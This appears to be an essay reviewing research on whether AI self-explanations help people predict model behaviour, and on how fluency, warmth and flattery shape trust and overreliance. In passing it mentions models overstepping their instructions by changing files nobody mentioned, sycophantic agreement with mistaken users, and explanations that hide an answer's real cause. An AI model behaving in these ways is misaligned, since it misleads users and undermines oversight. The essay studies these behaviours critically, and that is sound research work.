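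A person who comes to trust a model by asking it about recipes may not be able to rely on that opinion when the model does other work. Qu and colleagues found that the same model can overstep its instructions far more often in one product than in another, which she could hardly learn from its recipes. Researchers could test how conversation affects people's expectations by having only some participants chat with a model, then asking all of them how often it will change files nobody mentioned. Participants would be told which product the model is running in and could read the instructions it was given.

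## Testing whether a model's explanations improve predictions

The woman can also ask the model why it gave its answers, and it will reply with a self-explanation, usually a clear and sensible one. To test whether such explanations help people predict a model's behavior, researchers change a question slightly and ask people how the model will answer the new version.

### The test step by step

Suppose a model reads about a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure, and answers that he doesn't have heart disease. The test then goes like this:

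1. An observer reads the man's description and the model's answer, but no explanation.
2. She reads about another man, who is over sixty but otherwise the same, and predicts what the model will answer about him.
3. She reads the model's explanation of its answer about the younger man and predicts again.
4. The researcher gives the older man's description to the model and compares both predictions with its real answer.

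Suppose the model answers that the older man does have heart disease. The observer had good reason to expect this if the model's explanation gave the younger man's age as a reason for ruling out the disease. An explanation that covered only cholesterol and blood pressure would have led her to expect the same answer for both men, even if it was medically sound. The normalized gain is the change in her accuracy that the explanations produce over many such pairs, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

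The model doesn't have to diagnose patients accurately for this to work. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, no model answered the yes-or-no question correctly for more than 61 percent of the heart-disease patients.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) traces the measure, called simulatability, to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested which kinds of explanation help people predict a model's answers. They distinguished between predicting the explained answer and predicting the answer to a changed question. The second is the better test, because an explanation usually reveals the answer it explains. In 2024, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the second test to language models' explanations of themselves, but they measured only predictions made with the explanations. Mayne and colleagues added a comparison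 with predictions made without them.

### Language models as observers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models that were in use in early 2026 on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven collections. The collections covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who might quit, incomes, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, both questions in a pair came from existing records and differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, which can appear when researchers change one feature without adjusting the others.

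Five language models served as the observers making predictions. Explanations produced from 11.0 percent of the possible improvement for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent. Gains varied even more by subject than by model, averaging 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas, where the explanations of six models made predictions worse.

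Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, they did so 12 to 20 percent of the time. Warning them not to expect so many changes might have achieved some of this reduction. People without this tendency would have less to gain from the explanations.

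The researchers then tested whether it matters which model wrote the explanation. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows what share of the possible improvement each kind of explanation produced, for three models per family.

| Model family | Its own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
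| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's, which suggests that they contain some information an outsider doesn't have. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she was new to the company, and Sonnet's stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the changed version, the employee had been at the company for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they saw its own explanation and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

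But the advantage is small. Other models' explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the observers learned wasn't specific to the model they were predicting. They may have learned which features matter to language models in general, or only which features matter in medicine and personnel management. Either would still help them predict, but a user could easily mistake it for knowledge of how this particular model works.

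Hong and Roth found a similar pattern with questions about encyclopedia passages, using GPT-5 mini as the observer. GPT-5 mini exactly predicted 24.0 percentage points more of Llama 3 8B's answers when it read that model's step-by-step reasoning. The same reasoning raised its accuracy at predicting two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Explanations that models wrote after answering added only 2.8 to 4.5 points.

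Step-by-step reasoning may have had an unfair advantage here, because it can reveal the answer to the other question. In the paper's example of a successful prediction, the observer had to predict the model's answer to a question about when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning noted that the passage doesn't mention that office. Mayne and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen 3 models. Explanations written for the user helped observers more than the models' reasoning, which was over five times as long.

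### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. They report rates for ten of the models, from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. The name is a little strong, because some observers may already have been wrong before they read the explanation.

One of these cases is a version of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable accident. A driverless car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so continuing would kill the women and swerving would kill the men. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude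 Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

Anyone who believed the explanations would have expected both models to continue again. The switch suggests that the victims' sex mattered, but each model answered each version only once, so chance could also have contributed. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing arbitrarily because the task required a choice. That explanation could be true, and the test would still count it as misleading if the next arbitrary choice surprised all the observers.

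Most of the errors aren't due to chance, however. The researchers reran Qwen 3 32B many times and calculated how well an observer who always knew its most likely answer would predict its responses. That observer would achieve 77.8 percent of the possible improvement, while the model's explanations produced 35.6 percent.

Medical records are also an easy case for explanations, because the question lists nearly everything that could have affected the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd behavior in response to ordinary prompts, most of them from real users. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program, and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. A useful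 explanation would have to mention that the original names were misleading, which few readers would think of.

Five language models predicted whether changes like this would affect the behavior of two Qwen models, one small and one large. Seeing the Qwen models' explanations didn't improve the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the type of task was different. Their labels are also less affected by chance, because they compared how often the behavior occurred before and after each change and left out changes with a middling effect.

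A model's reasoning can also give a believable cause that isn't the main one. When Qwen 3 8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A user who accepted the model's reason would have expected the show's position to make no difference.

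### Results with people

Earlier in 2026, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth gave the test to 28 student volunteers for *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The volunteers predicted the answers of "the robot", which was GPT-4. When asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, the robot said no. The volunteers then had to predict whether it would give the same answer if the Oscars were altered to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

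For each follow-up question, participants rated their confidence, predicted yes or no, and wrote a short justification. In a later phase, they repeated this for the same questions but also saw the robot's explanation of its original answer. The bowling explanation mentioned that Oscars and pins have different shapes and weights, which suggests that the alteration would matter.

With explanations, participants became much more confident, as mentioned earlier, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. On the scale that Mayne and colleagues use, the gain is:

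(0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) ≈ 0.05

The explanations therefore delivered about 5 percent of the possible improvement, less than half the lowest figure for language models as observers. Even this small gain could be chance. If we treat the 700 predictions in each phase as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

The difference of 0.020 is smaller than one standard error. The data are compatible with explanations lowering accuracy by about 3 percentage points or raising it by about 7. A rise of 7 points would be 18 percent of the possible improvement, which is within the range for language models. People may therefore benefit more than the average suggests.

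The predictions weren't independent, because each person made many of them and saw the same questions twice. A proper calculation would need the number of predictions that changed. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a net gain of 14 if 14 predictions went from wrong to right and none went the other way, but it would easily explain the same gain if 84 improved and 70 got worse. The paper doesn't give this count, but it describes participants who abandoned a correct prediction after reading an explanation.

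The order of the phases makes the results harder to interpret. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, and the paper reports no group that answered the questions twice without them. Practice or a second look could have raised both confidence and accuracy. But people may have remembered their earlier predictions and stuck to them, which would hide any benefit from the explanations. The researchers could have avoided both problems by giving each participant explanations for a random half of the questions and showing every question only once.

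The study's guidelines may also have made people too confident, because the guidelines described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question" when it was about the original one. The bowling explanation ended with "So the answer is no", so a participant who thought it was about the altered Oscars would have been very sure that the robot would answer no.

Hong and Roth read their results more favorably, concluding that explanations help people predict the model, though modestly and unevenly. They take the written justifications as evidence that explanations helped when they contained a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. Some questions were also so easy that explanations could improve predictions only a little. For example, when the follow-up only replaced a word like "all" with "some", people were right 82 percent of the time without an explanation.

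Accuracy rose most, by 6 percentage points, when the follow-up question added background facts. With only 100 predictions of each type per phase, this gain could also be due to chance. On follow-ups that changed an assumption, like the one about the altered Oscars, people were right 36 percent of the time without explanations and 40 percent with them, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing. People seem to have misunderstood how the model handles such questions, and the explanations did little to correct this.

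### Why language models might gain more than people

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers scored the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also used language models as observers, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54 to 70 percent when it saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. But unlike the people, GPT-4.1 could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. It declined 36 percent of the time without explanations and 19 percent with them. If it had tossed a coin instead, its accuracy would have risen from about 72 to 79 percent. That gain of about 7 points is still 5 points larger than the gain for people, but the margin of error on the people's result is also about 5 points.

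The tasks and models also differed between studies. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, observers could compare two short lists of features. Hong and Roth's participants had to predict how an older model would respond to altered Oscars. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, language models gained nothing from explanations either, which suggests that the task matters a great deal. None of these studies gave people and language models the same patient descriptions, so we don't know how much of the gap between them would remain if they had the same task.

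People's limited attention may also matter. The Qwen 3 explanations in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues averaged 135 words, and a volunteer on the twentieth question may skim them, while a language model processes every word each time. Skimming is plausible, but the studies didn't measure how carefully people read.

Another possibility is anchoring, in which an observer assumes that the model will repeat its original answer. Hong and Roth measured this only with language models as observers. With explanations, these observers predicted the same answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up question. The effect was smaller for other kinds of follow-up. Some people wrote that they expected the same answer because the questions were similar, but the researchers didn't measure how common this was or whether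 explanations made it less common.

People may also read an explanation as an argument that the answer is correct. A list of reasons for a diagnosis can make it more convincing without showing what would change it. Hong and Roth describe participants who relied on a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One predicted that the model would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

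*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports this indirectly. People in the study answered questions with a language model's help, and they submitted the model's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. However, they were trying to answer the questions, not to predict what the model would say. Researchers could test this directly by asking people how likely an answer is to be correct and how likely the model is to change it for the older patient. If explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct but no better at predicting changes, that would be good evidence that people read explanations as arguments.

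Explanations that state what would change an answer might be more useful for prediction. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it, such as whether a movie review was positive. They then had each model judge its edited text. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

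Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify the key evidence before editing. The edits then more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable to people while being less useful for predicting what the model will do.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The rise in confidence among Hong and Roth's participants resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. This is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how things work. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that people feel they know how a zipper or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail, and then their confidence collapses.

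An explanation from an AI system could produce the same feeling. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving people's understanding of it. Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in explainable AI in 2021. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, their participants felt that they understood a system after seeing explanations of its behavior, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. This shows that people's feeling that they understand a system is weak evidence that they can predict it. The explanations may still have been useful, since people might have done even worse without them.

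Hong and Roth's experiment came closer to testing for the illusion than the loan study by He and colleagues, because it measured both confidence and predictions. However, participants rated their confidence before they wrote their justifications. With zippers and bicycles, having to explain how they work exposes the illusion, so a second rating after each justification would have been informative. If confidence had dropped back, the illusion would explain the earlier rise much better than practice would.

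## Separating fluency, length and friendliness from accuracy

An explanation can also persuade by how it reads. Suppose the woman gets two answers about her rental deposit with the same facts, one clear and well organized and the other clumsily written. She will probably find the clear one more believable.

### Why text that reads easily seems true

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take something in. According to the research reviewed in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), people often use this ease as a cue when judging whether something is true. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, cites similar findings that readers consider easier-to-read text more credible and of higher quality, regardless of its content.

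A person who writes clearly about tenancy law has usually spent some time on it, so clear writing is some evidence of knowledge. Suppose 80 percent of people's correct answers read smoothly and 40 percent of their wrong ones do. If half of all answers are correct, a smooth one has a 67 percent chance of being correct. But a language model writes smoothly nearly every time. If half of its answers are correct, and 98 percent of both its correct and wrong answers read smoothly, a smooth answer has only a 50 percent chance of being correct. A reader who judges the model's answers by their fluency, as they would a person's, will believe it too often.

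*Beyond "Made with AI"* describes a fluency trap, in which readers still treat polished text as if it took effort to write. In its experiment, 81 people gave fluent false texts an average score of 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .43). People who knew nothing about the subject would also have failed to tell the texts apart, so this result alone doesn't show that fluency misled the participants. To show that, researchers have to change a text's style while keeping its facts the same.

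### Changing the style without changing the facts

If a model writes a friendly answer and a neutral answer separately, the two may contain different facts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of friendliness. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) first had a neutral chatbot write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of six questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A warm chatbot then rewrote those answers with emotional words and emojis, beginning each with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further.

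Participants noticed the difference, rating the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 on average and the neutral one's at 4.78. However, the extra opening and closing lines probably made the warm answers longer, so any effect of warmth could partly be due to length. Participants could also keep chatting after the prepared answer, and the two chatbots' later replies may not have contained the same facts.

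A rewrite can also change how certain a text sounds. If "may reduce pain" becomes "reduces pain", a reader who finds the new version more convincing is reacting to a stronger claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes a check that other studies could use. Participants compared a person's description of a scientific finding with a language model's version, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that stated the claim more confidently. To take part, they had to agree with the majority on at least four of five trial pairs, so their judgments may have been more alike than those of ordinary readers.

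Researchers should test each style with both correct and incorrect answers. If a friendly tone raises people's estimates by ten points whether the answer is right or wrong, their discrimination stays the same. Their calibration gets worse if they were already too optimistic and may improve if they were too pessimistic. If the tone raises estimates only for wrong answers, it makes errors harder to detect, which is worse. For example, researchers could write a fluent and a curt version of a dialogue about a well-known novel, each with and without errors, and have each participant read one of the four. A prepared dialogue lets researchers control the content, but readers can't ask a follow-up question that might expose an error.

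Researchers also have to decide whether to ask participants afterwards how likely a particular answer is to be right, how credible the chatbot seems in general, or how well it will do on new questions. Most experiments on style use one of the first two measures, which don't show whether a pleasant style changes what people expect from the model's next answers.

### Model confidence and human confidence

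Steyvers and colleagues measured how much people believed individual answers and compared this with the model's own confidence. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini for trivia. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose, relative to the other options. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the answer and an explanation in words.

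In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table also shows results from a later experiment for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
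| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Area under the curve (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People who read the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, so useful information about the models' errors was missing from the explanations. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, their area under the curve was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others.

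The calibration gap is less consistent. It was large for the exam questions, where people mostly expected too much of the models, and small for trivia. Steyvers and colleagues also chose unusually hard questions, which can make people look too optimistic. GPT-4o mini answered 85 percent of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63 percent of the 336 in the experiment. People's failure to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain by the choice of questions.

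The researchers suggest two reasons why a model's explanation might sound more confident than the model is. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may teach models to write overly convincing ones. A model that has already given an answer may also continue with whatever text best fits that answer, including arguments for it. The experiments didn't test either suggestion. All three models are also several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

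### Longer explanations

Another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how confident they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest versions stated only the answer and a level of confidence in it, typically in nine words.

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. The data fit a difference in confidence between long and short explanations 25 times better than no difference, and the evidence that short explanations inspired more confidence than bare statements was stronger still. But longer explanations didn't help people spot errors. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for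 bare statements, and these data fit no difference about four times better than a difference.

Both figures are lower than the 0.59 or 0.60 for ordinary explanations, probably because of the study's design. Each answer came with "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of how confident the model was, so anyone who relied on those words would have been misled about as often as helped.

The experiment also didn't hold content fixed, because the model wrote a new explanation for each version and the longer ones usually gave more reasons. People can reasonably find an answer with four reasons more convincing than one with none, but they are mistaken if they assume that a model gives better reasons when it is right.

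The instructions sometimes changed the content in stranger ways. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was A, their velocity. When GPT-3.5 was asked to explain briefly why it was not sure of A, it ended by giving D as the correct answer. A reader who lost confidence in A after reading this was reacting to a contradiction as well as to cautious wording.

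### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the model sounded unsure only when it really was. Their rule uses the model's confidence, p, and two thresholds:

"I am not sure" if p is at or below the lower threshold

"I am somewhat sure" if p is between the thresholds

"I am sure" if p is above the upper threshold

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 65 and 75 percent, so an answer to which the model assigned a 46 percent probability would be worded as unsure.

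Matching the wording reduced calibration error and improved discrimination for all three models, as the table shows. With GPT-3.5, people's area under the curve rose from 0.589 to 0.694, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to the model's own 0.751.

But nobody in the experiment used a model that followed this rule. The researchers kept only the existing ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. They also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on those same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new people and questions. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the area under the curve was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203. On both measures, that is a little more than half of the improvement in the table. Many of those thresholds would be poor choices in practice, so the real benefit probably lies between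 this average and the result in the table. It could also be larger, because people who saw that "I am not sure" usually came before a wrong answer might learn to pay more attention to it.

In a third experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more certain or less certain, while the reasons stayed largely the same. With matched wording, the area under the curve was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, about as good as before. This is fairly strong evidence that people understand plain statements of uncertainty and adjust their estimates accordingly.

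Knowing which answers to doubt did not help people answer the exam questions themselves. Most didn't know enough about the subjects to find a better answer. A user who can look things up might benefit more.

### Conversational style and false health advice

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatbot that sounds more like a person in conversation makes people believe false information. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a list and got a false answer in a style either high or low in conversational cues. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives one example, the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

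People trusted the more conversational assistant more and found its information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines work mechanically and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. This belief has little to do with whether an assistant gets medical facts right, because an assistant may be right or wrong about chemotherapy whether or not it seems able to detect sadness.

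Participants were randomly assigned a style, so style is a good explanation for the difference in trust. But the assistant was always wrong, so anything that lowered trust made people's judgments more accurate. A curt style might make people just as doubtful of good advice, and the experiment included no correct answers to test this. The conversations were also very short, with only one prompt from a prepared list. Participants judged how credible the assistant and its information were, but didn't predict how it would answer other health questions.

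The study also varied whether people could check the answer. One group had no way to do so, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third group had to click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could click one if they wanted to. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. Trust fell among people who clicked, but the warning icon alone didn't lower it.

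The researchers randomly assigned the options, but people with the optional button chose whether to click it. Those who clicked may have been more skeptical already. Suppose half of every group are skeptics who rate the assistant 3 out of 7 and half are believers who rate it 5. If only the skeptics click, trust will be two points lower among those who clicked than among those who didn't, even if checking changed nobody's mind. Comparing everyone who had the optional button with everyone who had no button avoids this bias, because both groups would average 4.

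Comparing people who had to click with people who had no button is an even better way to measure the effect of checking, because neither group chose whether to click. McVerry reports the drop in trust among people who clicked "the verification buttons" without separating the required button from the optional one, so it's unclear how much of the drop would appear in that comparison.

Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggests that people vary a lot in how habitually they check. All 199 participants had a web search button beside every question. Of these, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit them. If people in Liao and Sundar's study were similar, those who clicked its optional button probably differed a lot from those who didn't.

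### Warmth and agreement with wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues also checked whether participants chose the same answer as the chatbot, which was right on three questions and wrong on three. When it was wrong, the odds of agreeing were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = .030). The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance.

Warmth may simply have made people agree more often, whether or not the chatbot was right, and the data support this reading at least as well. When the chatbot was right, the odds of agreeing were about 1.9 times as high with the warm version (p = .057). The effect was almost the same size when the chatbot was wrong, although only that one was significant at the usual 5 percent level. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. Even when the chatbot was wrong, the drop in accuracy could easily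 have been chance (p = .347), partly because a person who rejected its answer could still pick one of two other wrong options.

The analysis may also have hidden part of the effect. It compared people who gave the same ratings for their general trust in chatbots and for how hard the question was for the chatbot, but they gave those ratings after seeing its answers. If the chatbot's warmth raised their trust or made the questions seem easier for it, the analysis removed that part of warmth's effect.

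The study's closest measure to a reliability estimate is the rating of how hard a question was for the chatbot. People who thought a question was hard for it were much less likely to accept its answer, which helped them when the chatbot was wrong and hurt them when it was right. The researchers used the rating to explain agreement with the chatbot, but not to test whether warmth changes what people think a chatbot can do.

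Earlier results on warmth are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse, and another in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. In *Personalized to Persuade*, warmth had no significant effect on reliance. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, report a benefit from politeness in an experiment using a difficult quiz. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for the warm chatbot, since politeness need not involve emojis or praise, but it is a reason not to treat all pleasant manners as equivalent.

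Researchers could test whether warmth distorts predictions by giving two groups the same facts, one in a warm chat and the other in a neutral one, and then asking both how likely the model is to answer each of twenty new questions correctly. If the warm group's estimates were higher by the same amount for every question, warmth would have changed only people's overall estimate of the model's accuracy. If the warm group were also worse at identifying which questions the model gets wrong, the problem would be more serious and harder to correct.

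### When flattery lowers trust

Friendliness can also make people suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and it either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view.

Moving towards the user's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but made it seem less authentic and lowered trust when it was full of praise. Sun and Wang suggest that people take one friendly signal as sincere but suspect a motive when several come together. If so, a chatbot that agrees with its users in a neutral tone may mislead them more than one that also flatters them.

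The experiment measured trust as a general attitude towards the chatbot. Whether self-driving cars are a good idea is a matter of opinion, so there were no right or wrong answers to compare that trust with. Sun and Wang plausibly warn that neutral agreement could lead people to trust models beyond their abilities, but a discussion of opinions can't show that it does.

*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested a model that agreed with users about facts even when the users were mistaken. Across three parts of a task, participants with this model chose to trust it 58 percent of the time. Their self-reported trust fell, while it rose in the comparison group. But the flattering model also gave false information, so people who trusted it less may have been reacting to its errors. If so, they sensibly lowered their estimate of its reliability, and the result doesn't show that they dislike flattery.

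According to *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), humanlike designs reliably lead people to see more human qualities in a chatbot, but features that increase trust in some cultures may reduce it in others. An average across several countries could therefore show no effect on trust even if the design changed it in each country.

A humanlike design can change which tasks people expect a system to do well, even if their overall trust stays the same. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented an AI system as the humanlike assistant Morgan, fewer people found the best way to divide the problems, an effect that a single trust rating at the end would not have shown.

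## Telling overreliance from justified reliance

Suppose the woman already believes that her landlord has to return her deposit within a month. The model gives her the same answer, and she acts on it. In a log of the chat, she would appear to have followed its advice, but she would have done the same thing without asking. Her agreement isn't in itself overreliance, because the model may be right, and if it is wrong, she had already made the same mistake on her own.

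Agreement is still a common measure of reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 8 reported how often people agreed with an AI system, and 8 reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

### Counting good and bad changes of mind

To find out what advice changed, researchers have to know what people thought before they saw it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use a procedure in which a person gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. They calculate two rates:

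Correct switching = times the person switched to the right answer / times the person was wrong and the AI was right

Holding firm = times the person kept the right answer / times the person was right and the AI was wrong

They call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell from those cases whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

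Suppose the woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions about tenancy law, sees the model's answers and can then change her own. She never changes an answer that matches the model's. The numbers are invented.

| Her first answer | Model's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

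Her rate of correct switching is 30/40, or 0.75, and her rate of holding firm is 8/20, or 0.40. She changed 30 wrong answers to right ones and 12 right answers to wrong ones, so she ends with 73 right answers, 18 more than she started with. The model helped her a great deal, but she overrelied on it in those 12 cases. Her final answers agree with the model's on 82 questions, but we couldn't work out any of this from that number alone.

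An older measure of overreliance counts every case where the user gives the same wrong answer as the model. That gives 17 out of 25, but she had already made 5 of those 17 mistakes before she saw any advice.

An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that the two rates can mislead when read separately. In it, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews shown. For some participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. These explanations raised the rate of correct switching from 29.6 to 38.9 percent (p = .05), while the rate of holding firm barely changed, from 71.9 to 69.5 percent.

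Without explanations, people were stubborn and showed little sign that they could tell the AI's good advice from bad. They held firm against wrong advice 71.9 percent of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognize it. But a review is either genuine or fake, so they switched to the AI's answer the other 28.1 percent of the time, almost the same as the 29.6 percent when the AI was right. Explanations raised switching by 9.3 points when the AI was right and by 2.4 when it was wrong. This is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the gap of about 7 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is roughly 6 if we treat the two results as independent.

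*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns against this kind of misreading. In its experiment, explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them.

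Asking for a first answer also has a drawback, because it makes people think about the question before they see any advice, and they may feel committed to what they said. A user who goes straight to a chatbot has no first answer to defend, so she may follow the chatbot's advice more readily than people did in these experiments.

### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

The woman spoiled 12 answers, but she would have done better by following the model every time, since it was right on 75 questions and she was right on 73. If she could not tell which of its answers were wrong, she relied on it too little.

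If she could have told them apart perfectly, she would have switched on 40 questions and got 95 right. She switched on 42, so by this standard she relied on the model slightly too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to divide up the loss. Someone who also switched 42 times, but always where it helped most, would get 93 right. Of the 22 answers the woman lost compared with a perfect judge, 2 come from switching too often and 20 from switching on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the model less would do little for her.

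How much of that loss she could have avoided depends on how well she could tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones. If they looked the same, she could not have reached 95.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues for judging reliance by the strategy rather than by the outcome of a particular case. A banker may receive two identical loan applications and follow the same AI advice on both. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, judging by outcome makes her right once and wrong once, though she had no way to tell the applications apart. Judged by strategy, reliance is appropriate if the person could expect the AI to do better than she would.

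I would keep both ideas, which answer different questions.

When "overreliance" means accepting a wrong answer, it describes only the outcome. Whether the person should have known better depends on how reliable she thought the model was and what evidence she had for thinking so.

### Advice that is almost always wrong

Researchers can rule out sensible delegation by making the advice bad. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model they used almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

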